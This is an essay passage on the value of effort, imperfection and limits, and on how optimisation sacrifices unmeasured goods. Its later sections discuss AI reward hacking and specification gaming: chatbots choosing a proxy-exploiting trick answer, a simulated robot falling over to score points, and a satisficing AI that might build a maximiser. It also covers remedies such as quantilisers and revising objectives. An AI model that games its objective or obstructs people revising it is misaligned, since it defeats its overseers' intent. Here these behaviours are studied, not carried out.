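Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested what happens when AI removes the effort, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024). Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised maths with their usual materials, with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a tutoring version that gave hints prepared with teachers and was told not to reveal answers. They then took a test without any help. These are the results compared with those of pupils who had no AI:

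| AI used in practice | Practice score | Later test score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | About the same |

Many pupils with the ordinary chatbot asked it for the answer and did not realise they had learned less. The hints largely prevented the harm, but pupils who received them did far better while practising without showing a clear gain on the test. The trial covered a small part of one school's maths course, and the chatbot often got the problems wrong. A more accurate chatbot would mislead pupils less but might also give them less reason to check its work.

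Newer trials suggest that how help is designed matters more than whether it comes from AI. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) studied 194 physics students at Harvard, who learned one topic in an active class and another from an AI tutor that took them through problems step by step. The typical student learned more than twice as much from the tutor as from the class, and in less time. The tests came soon after the lessons, so they did not measure what students remembered a month later.

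In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and scored 50% on a quiz about the library, against 67% for those who worked without AI. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who let it write the code. But developers with the assistant chose how to use it, so the more curious ones may have learned more anyway.

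These trials give good evidence that effort is useful for learning, but not that it is good in itself, since Kestin's students learned more in less time and it is hard to see what they lost. The evidence that mistakes have value is less direct, because a pupil can make the effort and get every answer right.

The law professor Brett Frischmann makes a broader case for friction in Scientific American's *Algorithm and Blues*. He thinks engineers and economists too easily dismiss the value of waiting, browsing, getting lost and failing. A supermarket queue gives shoppers time to talk to a neighbour or reconsider a purchase. Frischmann offers no data on how often they do either, and standing in a queue may be painful for some shoppers. The Dutch supermarket chain Jumbo has opened slow checkouts for customers who want to chat, so they can do so without making everyone else wait.

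### Talents as gifts

The American political philosopher Michael Sandel defends human limits with an argument that does not depend on what people learn from them. In *The Case Against Perfection* (2004), he asks what would be wrong with parents choosing their children's genetic traits, or athletes improving their muscles, if the methods were safe and everyone could use them.

Sandel finds the usual objections to enhancement too weak. One is that designing a child takes away her freedom, but no child chooses her own genes. Another is that enhanced athletes would have an unfair advantage, but some athletes have always had better genes than others. A third is that making some children taller makes the rest relatively shorter, which could start an expensive race. He replies that a government could tax those who buy height and compensate those who do not.

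Sandel thinks the main problem is the wish to master everything about human nature. This wish makes people forget that their talents are partly gifts, which they did not earn and may not use however they like. Parents are well placed to learn this because they love children whose qualities they did not choose. Sandel calls the attitude they learn "openness to the unbidden", a phrase he borrows from the theologian William May.

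Sandel does not conclude that parents should leave children as they are. May distinguishes accepting love, which affirms a child as she is, from transforming love, which seeks to improve her life, and thinks each goes wrong without the other. Sandel also supports treating illness, because he thinks healing lets a child's natural abilities flourish. He accepts that genetic enhancement resembles intensive coaching and tutoring, but sees this as a reason to worry about coaching and tutoring too.

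Sandel argues that humility, responsibility and solidarity would suffer if people no longer saw talents as gifts. People would be responsible for more of what happens to them. A coach who now blames a basketball player for standing in the wrong place might one day blame him for being too short. Successful people would find it easier to believe they deserved everything they had, and would see less reason to share it. Sandel returned to this theme in *The Tyranny of Merit*, which Theos (2020), a British religious think tank, says revisits arguments from his work on enhancement.

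Sandel compares solidarity to insurance. Suppose ten people each have a 1 in 10 chance of needing treatment that costs £10,000. If nobody knows who will need it, each can pay £1,000 into a common fund. If a genetic test then identifies the person who will fall ill, the other nine have no selfish reason to stay in the fund, and if they leave, she must pay the full £10,000 herself.

The example shows that ignorance can support cooperation, but a law requiring all ten to contribute would support it too. Sandel admits that his larger worry, that enhancement would weaken people's moral feelings, is more speculative. It is also unclear why an enhanced child should feel self-made. She would owe her talents to her parents and doctors, and would have done no more to earn them than a child who got them by luck.

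Sandel's distinction between healing and enhancement is hard to apply. Some parents he describes ask why it should matter whether a boy is short because he lacks growth hormone or because his parents are short, when other people will treat him the same way. If only the boy who lacks the hormone counts as ill, Sandel's argument may imply that the boy with short parents should accept a disadvantage that a doctor could remove.

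Sandel also uses the idea of giftedness to argue against assisted suicide. In response, Commonweal's *Public Philosophy* points out that someone with agonising terminal cancer can reasonably conclude that the gift of life has become a curse. Giftedness is a reason for humility in people who are doing well, but it is much less convincing as advice to people who are suffering.

### Too much goodness

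People have limited time, so pursuing one kind of excellence as far as possible means neglecting others. In *Moral Saints*, the American philosopher Susan Wolf (1982) says she thinks this is true even of moral goodness. She defines a moral saint as someone whose every action is as morally good as possible, and says she is glad that neither she nor the people she cares about most are saints.

Wolf describes two kinds of moral saint. A loving saint is happiest when other people are happy, while a rational saint may want the same things as everyone else but gives them up out of duty. Both spend time helping others that they could have spent learning the oboe or reading Victorian novels. In the teaching handout *Wolf on Moral Saints*, Sider quotes her claim that a saint's moral virtues "are apt to crowd out the nonmoral virtues".

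Suppose a woman has 20 free hours a week, and an hour at a food bank always does more moral good than an hour of music. If she maximises moral good, she will spend all 20 hours at the food bank, and discovering a talent for music will not change this unless it helps her raise money for the hungry. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, music is an omitted good that competes for a fixed resource. Wolf's example is more troubling than most of theirs because moral good is hardly a crude proxy.

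Robert Adams (1984), in *Saints*, replies that Wolf misdescribed saints. He says that the people who first come to mind, such as St Francis, fascinated almost everyone who dealt with them, and that there are joys only saints can know. Carbonell (2009), in *What Moral Saints Look Like*, reaches a similar conclusion from a living example, and finds that such a life "is not so bad after all".

These replies weaken the idea that very good people must be dull. They are less effective against Wolf's definition, which is so strict that St Francis may not have met it. He would have fallen short if he ever sang when he could have been nursing a leper, yet his singing may be part of why people loved him.

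In Wolf's example, a woman who practises the oboe falls short as a moral saint but becomes a better musician, so what looks like imperfection on one measure is excellence on another. This supports value pluralism more than a liking for flaws, and Wolf does not praise cruelty or laziness. It also leaves open the hard question of how much help a hungry person can demand of someone who spends her time practising music.

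### The Pope's letter on AI

Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a letter setting out Church teaching, applies religious ideas about human limits directly to AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, and the Vatican published it ten days later. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) notes that the signing date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, an earlier pope's letter about the condition of industrial workers.

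Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* covers the encyclical's presentation in Rome, where Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández said that one of the letter's central arguments is that AI cannot replicate the human capacity to suffer, grow and love. He quoted its description of lessons "etched like scars", which preserve "a memory of the journey taken between freedom and falls, dreams and disappointments". On this view, past failures are part of who a person is, and a system that gave the same answers without that history would not be the person's equal.

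Another cardinal, Michael Czerny, said that human beings "always transcend the sum of their achievements, their data profiles" and any technical simulation. If so, the number of parcels a warehouse worker packs in an hour does not measure her worth. Fernández based this view on a dignity that God gives to everyone. People who do not believe in God can reject that basis and still agree that a slow worker matters as much as a fast one.

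People can value the memory of a failure without wanting more failures, just as a man may be glad of what he learned from a bankruptcy but not wish one on his daughter. Speakers at the encyclical's presentation said it also criticises the exploitation of workers and the mining that supplies AI hardware, so it does not treat all hardship as a lesson.

### Laws written for partial enforcement

A police officer who lets a driver off with a warning has not enforced the law fully. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that this kind of imperfection protects people, because legislators probably assumed that enforcement would always take time and money. The police could never catch everyone, so they would concentrate on the worst cases.

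Suppose a driver briefly exceeds the speed limit twice on each of 250 working days, and the fine is £100. If the police catch 1 in 500 of these lapses, she pays about £100 a year. If a computer catches them all, she pays £50,000, although nobody has voted for a harsher law.

Hartzog and colleagues divide law enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action. For speeding, these might be a camera, a decision about guilt and a ticket. They propose that whenever a government automates one of these stages, it should deliberately keep some human judgement or inefficiency in the others. If cameras watch every road, for example, a person could review the pictures before anyone receives a ticket, and another could hear appeals. Legal procedure can also create inefficiency, as when police need authorisation to tap a phone even though the tap is cheap.

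Some argue against perfect law enforcement for reasons besides cost. A driver may be speeding to get someone to hospital, or a work crew may have left a temporary speed limit sign on an empty motorway. A program can allow only for circumstances that its designers foresaw. Perfect enforcement would also prevent the kind of principled lawbreaking that Martin Luther King used to change unjust laws.

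### Fifty-two versions of one speed limit

The same team had already tested how programmers would automate the enforcement of a speed limit. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre, which studies practical ethics, the team recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute. They then asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write software that counted the violations and issued mock tickets. Robohub, a robotics news site, reported on the team's presentation of the results.

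The programmers had the same recorded speeds and speed limits, but their programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every recording above the limit. Hartzog and colleagues say that a typical driver could receive more than 500 tickets in the hour. That route never had more than two police cars in a day, and often had none.

A passage from the study that Slashdot quotes explains part of the difference. The programmers had to decide whether each recording was a separate offence, whether an unbroken series of them was a single offence, and whether its length should affect the penalty. For example, a car that records its speed every second might exceed the limit three times, for 10, 20 and 60 seconds. During the longest stretch it stays 8 mph over, and in the others it is never more than 3 mph over:

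| One ticket for each | Tickets |
| --- | --- |
| Recording above the limit | 90 |
| Unbroken stretch above the limit | 3 |
| Stretch more than 5 mph above the limit | 1 |
| Stretch more than 10 mph above the limit | 0 |

One group of programmers received a specification that lawyers had reviewed. Their programs still disagreed, though less. Automation had therefore moved discretion from police officers to programmers, who had no legal training and made each choice once, for all drivers.

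Such choices can do much more harm than a mock ticket. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) describes American benefit systems in which programmers had embedded incorrect rules, usually by accident. The systems cut or ended people's benefits without explanation and often kept no record that would have helped anyone find the error.

### Could a better law replace discretion?

If perfect enforcement makes a £100 fine too harsh, legislators can lower it. In the example above, a fine of 20p for every lapse would cost the driver the same £100 a year and remove the luck of who gets caught. The speed limit could also allow a small margin, and the law could list emergencies as exceptions. In these cases, partial enforcement only makes up for a badly written law.

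Rewriting the law has its own problems. Drivers might treat a 20p fine as a price for speeding, much as parents in Haifa may have treated the fine for lateness. No list of exceptions will cover every emergency, so somebody still has to hear drivers who had a good reason that legislators didn't foresee. And legislators may not change the fine before the cameras arrive.

Discretion creates a serious risk of bias, because an officer who can excuse drivers may excuse only those he likes. Bail judges in Kentucky, for example, showed bias in their overrides. Hartzog and colleagues accept that automation can reduce bias by applying the same standard to everyone.

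A consistent camera can still contribute to an unequal result, depending on where a city puts it and who can afford the fine. Gipson Rankin, Moses and Powers argue in *Automated Stategraft* (2024) that American cities have used automated traffic enforcement to fill gaps in their budgets, and that Black communities increasingly bear the burden. A city that wants fair enforcement therefore has to compare the pattern of tickets under officers and under cameras, because removing the officer is not enough to ensure it.

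Keeping a person in the process may also help less than expected. Hartzog and colleagues cite evidence of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer despite signs that the computer is faulty. A clerk who approves 500 tickets an hour is unlikely to notice the one driver who was on her way to hospital. Discretion protects people only if officials have time to use it and others can check how they use it.

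### Who pays for the imperfection

Praise of imperfection is easiest to accept from people who bear its consequences. A pupil who gets a practice equation wrong loses a few minutes and may learn something, but when a hospital gives the wrong dose, the hospital learns from a mistake that harms the patient. Many official mistakes also harm people with little money or time to contest them, such as benefit claimants and defendants awaiting bail. The evidence on bail decisions gives these people no reason to value human error.

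Mistakes are valuable at most as a way to learn, and only where they do little harm. A trainee surgeon, for example, should make hers on a simulator. If she could become equally skilled without making mistakes, she would have no reason to make them.

The case for discretion is stronger, but discretion is still valuable mainly as a safeguard. Part of its appeal may go beyond that, since a driver who has to explain herself may want another person to listen, and feel insulted by a machine even if it cancels her ticket just as quickly. But listening does not require inconsistency, because an official could hear every driver's reasons and treat similar reasons alike.

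The value of having limits and needing others is the easiest to defend against the objections, provided that the defence does not extend to all limits. Illness and poverty are limits too, and people who praise acceptance can end up excusing preventable suffering. Many disabled people have campaigned for ramps and paid assistants so that they would not have to rely on favours.

But needing other people is part of some relationships, as well as a reason to start them. If two friends could never help, comfort or teach each other anything, their friendship would be poorer, even if machines met all their needs. This suggests that some mutual need is good in itself. It is no reason to withhold a cure, though. A man whose arthritis goes away will still need his daughter's company, even if he no longer needs her to do his shopping.

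## Can better or weaker optimisation protect what is left out?

Once the clinic's manager knows that her timetabling program sacrifices continuity of care, she has several ways to protect it. She can add continuity to the program's objective, optimise less aggressively for the number of patients seen, let patients help choose the goals, or keep some of the clinic's work out of the program.

### Adding measures and setting floors

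Adding a measure works best when a good is familiar and easy to count, as chronic illnesses were for the company whose algorithm predicted health costs. The new measure also needs a weight. If the manager decides that a visit to the usual doctor is worth a fifth of an extra appointment, the program will trade one for the other at that rate. Pluralists will object that she made up the rate.

A floor needs only a minimum, which does not have to be exact. In the recommender example, floors on the two omitted goods would lead to these results, out of a possible 20:

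| Floor on diversity and well-being | Final utility |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 14.1 |
| 2 | 17.6 |
| 4 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 16.0 |

Any floor from 4 to 6 gets within 3% of the best result, so a regulator with only a rough idea of the right level could still help a lot. But enforcing the floor requires measuring both goods. If the platform could measure only diversity and kept that at 4, well-being would fall to zero and utility would end at 17.0, an improvement about half as large as two floors would bring.

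A better objective may not be enough for systems that learn from data. Maier and colleagues point out that a trained model rarely satisfies its objective exactly, partly because its training data are incomplete and its training stops early. A program trained to recognise insects in photographs may learn to detect leaves instead, and fail when an insect sits on something else. Designers who add something of value to the objective therefore still have to check how the finished system affects it.

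### Leaving everything else alone

Another option is to let a system improve the measured goods only in ways that leave every omitted good unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this prevents over-optimisation if the proxy matches how people value the measured goods, given the current levels of the omitted ones. Since the omitted goods do not change, any rise in the proxy is then an equal rise in overall welfare.

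How much this rule achieves depends on the starting point. If the recommender starts with 3 of everything, it can raise revenue and engagement to 6.4 each while leaving diversity and well-being at 3. This brings utility to 18.8, compared with 14.1 if it may cut the omitted goods. If it starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, it has no spare capacity. Utility then stays at 16, because the rule blocks useful trades as well as harmful ones.

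The rule also favours whoever benefits from the existing arrangement. Boston's old school timetable, for example, would have been hard to change if nobody's start time could get worse. A system can also hardly avoid affecting goods its designers never thought of. Researchers have tried limiting how much a system changes the world overall, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that doing this reliably will remain difficult.

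### Revising the objective

People can also replace the proxy at regular intervals as losses appear. This guarantees very little if the system might take any action that raises its score. It could destroy most of a platform's diversity before the first review for a tiny gain in revenue, so only switching it off immediately would guarantee no loss.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it cuts an omitted good only to free resources for a counted one and wastes none of those resources. They define a good's sensitivity as the welfare people would gain from spending a little more of the shared resource on it. If the proxy counts the goods with the highest sensitivities, any small, efficient improvement in the proxy also improves welfare. People can keep welfare rising by choosing a new proxy before the system has moved too far.

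In the recommender example, a good at level x has a sensitivity of 1/(2x). At the start, this is 1/2 for revenue and engagement and 1/14 for diversity and well-being, so the designers were right to count revenue and engagement. Once those two rise above 5 and the others fall below it, diversity and well-being have the higher sensitivity and together make the best proxy, though they are harder to measure. Revising the proxy lets the system count fewer goods at once, but people still have to notice which uncounted good has become scarce.

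Revising the proxy can stall before it reaches the best state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that combining it with the rule about leaving other goods alone solves this. In each round, the proxy counts the most and the least sensitive goods, and the system holds the rest fixed. Starting from 1, 1, 7 and 7, two rounds are enough:

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
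| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| After trading well-being for revenue | 5 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 18 |
| After trading diversity for engagement | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

This result holds only if all the earlier assumptions are met and trade-offs are smooth and get steadily worse as any one good increases. People must also be able to revise the proxy before the system does much damage, and the system must not obstruct them. In Texas, the harm to low-scoring pupils' earnings appeared only years after their schools had moved them into special education, so an annual review of the ratings would have missed it.

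Revising the objective also assumes that people's values stay the same. A manager like Omar, who has come to judge a clinic by how many patients it sees, could review its objective every month and find nothing to change.

### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) described two ways to make a planning problem manageable. Planners can simplify the world until a computer can find the best plan for the simplified version, or they can keep more of the real world in the model and accept a plan that is good enough.

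Simon was mainly concerned with the limits of knowledge and computing power, not with omitted goods. But his second approach can protect those goods, because it lets planners keep features that would make the optimum too hard to compute.

Satisficing also suits people who have several goals and can't say how much of one they would give up for another. According to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech*, firms of the kind Simon described may have to reach several "partly contradictory goals" at once. The clinic's manager could accept any timetable with at least 350 patients a week and at least 60% of visits with the usual doctor, without deciding how many appointments continuity is worth. Of the three timetables in the earlier example, B (400 patients and 80%) and C (380 and 70%) pass.

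However, she might stop at C, although B is better on both measures. She can avoid this by comparing all the acceptable timetables before she chooses, but then she loses some of the time that satisficing was supposed to save.

A threshold also puts no limit on how a system reaches it. If the manager forgets to mention continuity, a timetable with 500 patients and no continuity would still meet her threshold. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an AI research institute's summary of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, raises a more extreme worry. An AI system told to achieve a good enough result might build a second system that maximises, since this could be a very effective way to pass the threshold.

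### Quantilisers

Taylor proposed a more precise way to limit optimisation, called a quantiliser. It starts with a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the timetables that experienced schedulers tend to write. It ranks these by the objective and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth. With q = 1, it imitates the schedulers, and as q shrinks towards zero, it behaves more like a maximiser.

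Suppose the schedulers would choose a particular timetable with probability p. At worst, the whole of that probability lies in the top tenth. Restricting the choice to the top tenth multiplies the probability of everything in it by 10, so the quantiliser chooses this timetable with probability at most 10p. The same is true of every timetable. For any cost c that is never negative, it follows that

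average cost under the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × average cost under the trusted distribution

If one in every thousand of the schedulers' timetables leaves a dangerous gap in emergency cover, and the gap does £1 million of harm, the average harm is £1,000 per timetable. A 0.1-quantiliser does at most £10,000 of harm on average, even if the timetable with the gap gets the highest score. In that case, a maximiser would choose that timetable every time, doing £1 million of harm.

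The limit holds even if nobody knows what the harm is. Quantilisers are therefore one of the few remedies that, unlike a new measure or an ordinary floor, can protect goods nobody has thought of.

An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how moderate pressure can also give better results than either extreme. A chatbot can give three answers:

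| | Probability | True quality | Proxy score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good answer | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Fair answer | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Rare trick | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The paper uses these figures to show how a maximiser ends up choosing the trick. Quantilisers with the same figures would do as follows:

| Fraction q | Chance of the trick | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
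| 1 (no optimisation) | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.621 | 0.880 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.624 | 0.800 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Choosing from the top half captures nearly all the available quality. Pushing further raises the proxy score slightly and makes the answers worse.

### What quantilisers give up

The limit applies to brilliant actions as well as dangerous ones. If the schedulers would think of an exceptional timetable once in 10,000 attempts, a 0.1-quantiliser will choose it at most once in 1,000. MIRI accepts that avoiding extraordinary strategies reduces the benefits of advanced AI as well as the risks. Quantilisers may therefore not be much of an improvement for someone who worries that optimisation blocks creativity.

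The guarantee also depends on how good the trusted distribution is. If the schedulers already neglect patients who rarely complain, a limit of ten times the harm they usually cause offers little protection. MIRI adds that quantilisers behave poorly over repeated choices. Some harms depend on a combination of choices, such as closing two neighbouring clinics in the same week. If a 0.1-quantiliser makes the two choices separately, it could pick that combination up to 10 × 10 = 100 times as often as the people it imitates, or up to 1,000 times as often for a combination of three choices.

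Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that quantilization gives the best guarantee when the proxy may greatly overrate an action but cannot underrate one by more than a fixed amount. If the proxy can be wrong without limit in both directions, only imitating people gives any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilisers in three computer games with flawed objectives. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forwards but scored points for leaning forwards, and the maximiser learned to fall over. Quantilisers did better than maximisers in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game and did somewhat worse in the other two. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilisation "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which is more favourable than these results. Imitation did better even in pinball, the only game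 in which the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilisers learned from a limited number of human demonstrations and only approximated the ideal method.

Weak optimisation can do harm from the start if the proxy is wrong about common actions as well as rare ones. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two faulty proxies in a calculation with five possible outputs. When the proxy overrated rare outputs, true reward rose from 0.31 to about 0.67 before falling, but when the proxy was wrong about common outputs, true reward fell as soon as optimisation began. Even a method that strictly limited optimisation reduced true reward to about 0.04, while the proxy score reached 0.87.

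### Finding the stopping point

Someone who can occasionally measure the true goal can use those measurements to decide how hard to optimise a proxy. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied methods that generate several answers and use a proxy to pick one. They proved that, under certain conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as optimisation pressure increases. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If it rises and then falls, it is best to stop at the peak.

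Their method for finding the peak needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. They tested it on 60,000 answers to a single request, with a proxy that was accurate except for the top 5%, where a higher score meant a worse answer. The program drew an answer at random, with better odds for higher scores, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. With the odds set by their method, average true quality was about 10% higher when the program had around 50 or more answers to choose from.

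Maier and colleagues argue for a limit on optimising general-purpose AI because nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm. Khalaf and colleagues' result suggests that this is too pessimistic for narrow tasks where a slower, more reliable judge can score a sample. The result doesn't help with a good that nobody can score. If a loss would also be irreversible, as Maier and colleagues fear with very capable systems, it would be too late to stop once the harm was visible.

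### Letting people set the goals

Using a quantiliser does not resolve the political complaint, because someone still chooses the objective, the trusted distribution and q. A few researchers have tried letting the people a system affects choose its goals.

In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a charity in Pittsburgh that sends surplus food from shops to organisations such as food pantries. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipients each helped build a model of how they thought donations should be shared. Some compared pairs of imaginary recipients that differed in distance, poverty and how recently they had received food, and others wrote their own rules. For each donation, every model ranked the possible recipients. The system combined the rankings with a Borda count, which gives a recipient more points the higher it appears on each list.

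Lee and colleagues report that participants felt their models represented their beliefs, and that the combined system distributed food more fairly than the charity had before. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how staff had made decisions. But this was a small project with a charity whose supporters broadly shared its purpose. Participants also had to decide how much each group's vote should count, which is itself a political question.

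A larger trial, *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained one model on the rules with broad support and another on the company's own rules. The two did about equally well on tests of language and maths, and the one trained on the public's rules showed less social bias. Anthropic still decided how to run the exercise and what to do with the result.

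Both trials address the political view better than they address the other views. A thousand people can all overlook the same good, and voting does not show them how a metric will affect their values. A Borda count also turns every set of answers into a ranking, so someone who cannot rank two recipients must answer as if she could.

### Keeping some activities free of targets

The remaining option is to set no target for an activity. This makes most sense when measuring the activity would spoil it, or when nobody can tell in advance which results will matter. Raz, for example, thinks putting a price on companionship would spoil it.

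Simon made the second argument about research. He called it a fallacy to think that fundamental inquiry is worthwhile only if its relevance to policy is "immediate and obvious", because discoveries that seemed idle have often proved very useful. He thought it equally wrong to suppose that research that starts from a practical problem cannot be fundamental. Part of his case rests on benefits that arrive later, so a defender of optimisation could agree with it and conclude only that research needs a longer deadline.

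Defenders also reply that an activity without a target still has costs, which may go unnoticed. Suppose a university has 100 lecturers on £60,000 a year and lets them spend one day in five on whatever interests them. This costs £1.2 million a year in salaries, and students may have larger classes as a result. If the university never works this out, it cannot ask whether students would have been better off with the extra teaching that 20 more lecturers could provide.

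The university can publish the total cost without scoring what each lecturer does with her free day. People can then argue about whether lecturers should get one free day or half a day. The total doesn't measure what the free days are worth, so people will have to judge that for themselves, including lecturers who enjoy having them.

Removing an activity's target also does little to protect it if the same people face strong targets for something else, as with follow-up appointments at the English eye hospital. Holmström and Milgrom's analysis of workers with several tasks suggests giving the tasks to different people. A school could pay one teacher a bonus for test results and another a fixed salary to run a science club, with a budget that the head teacher cannot move to test preparation. The club may still waste money, so someone should visit it occasionally.
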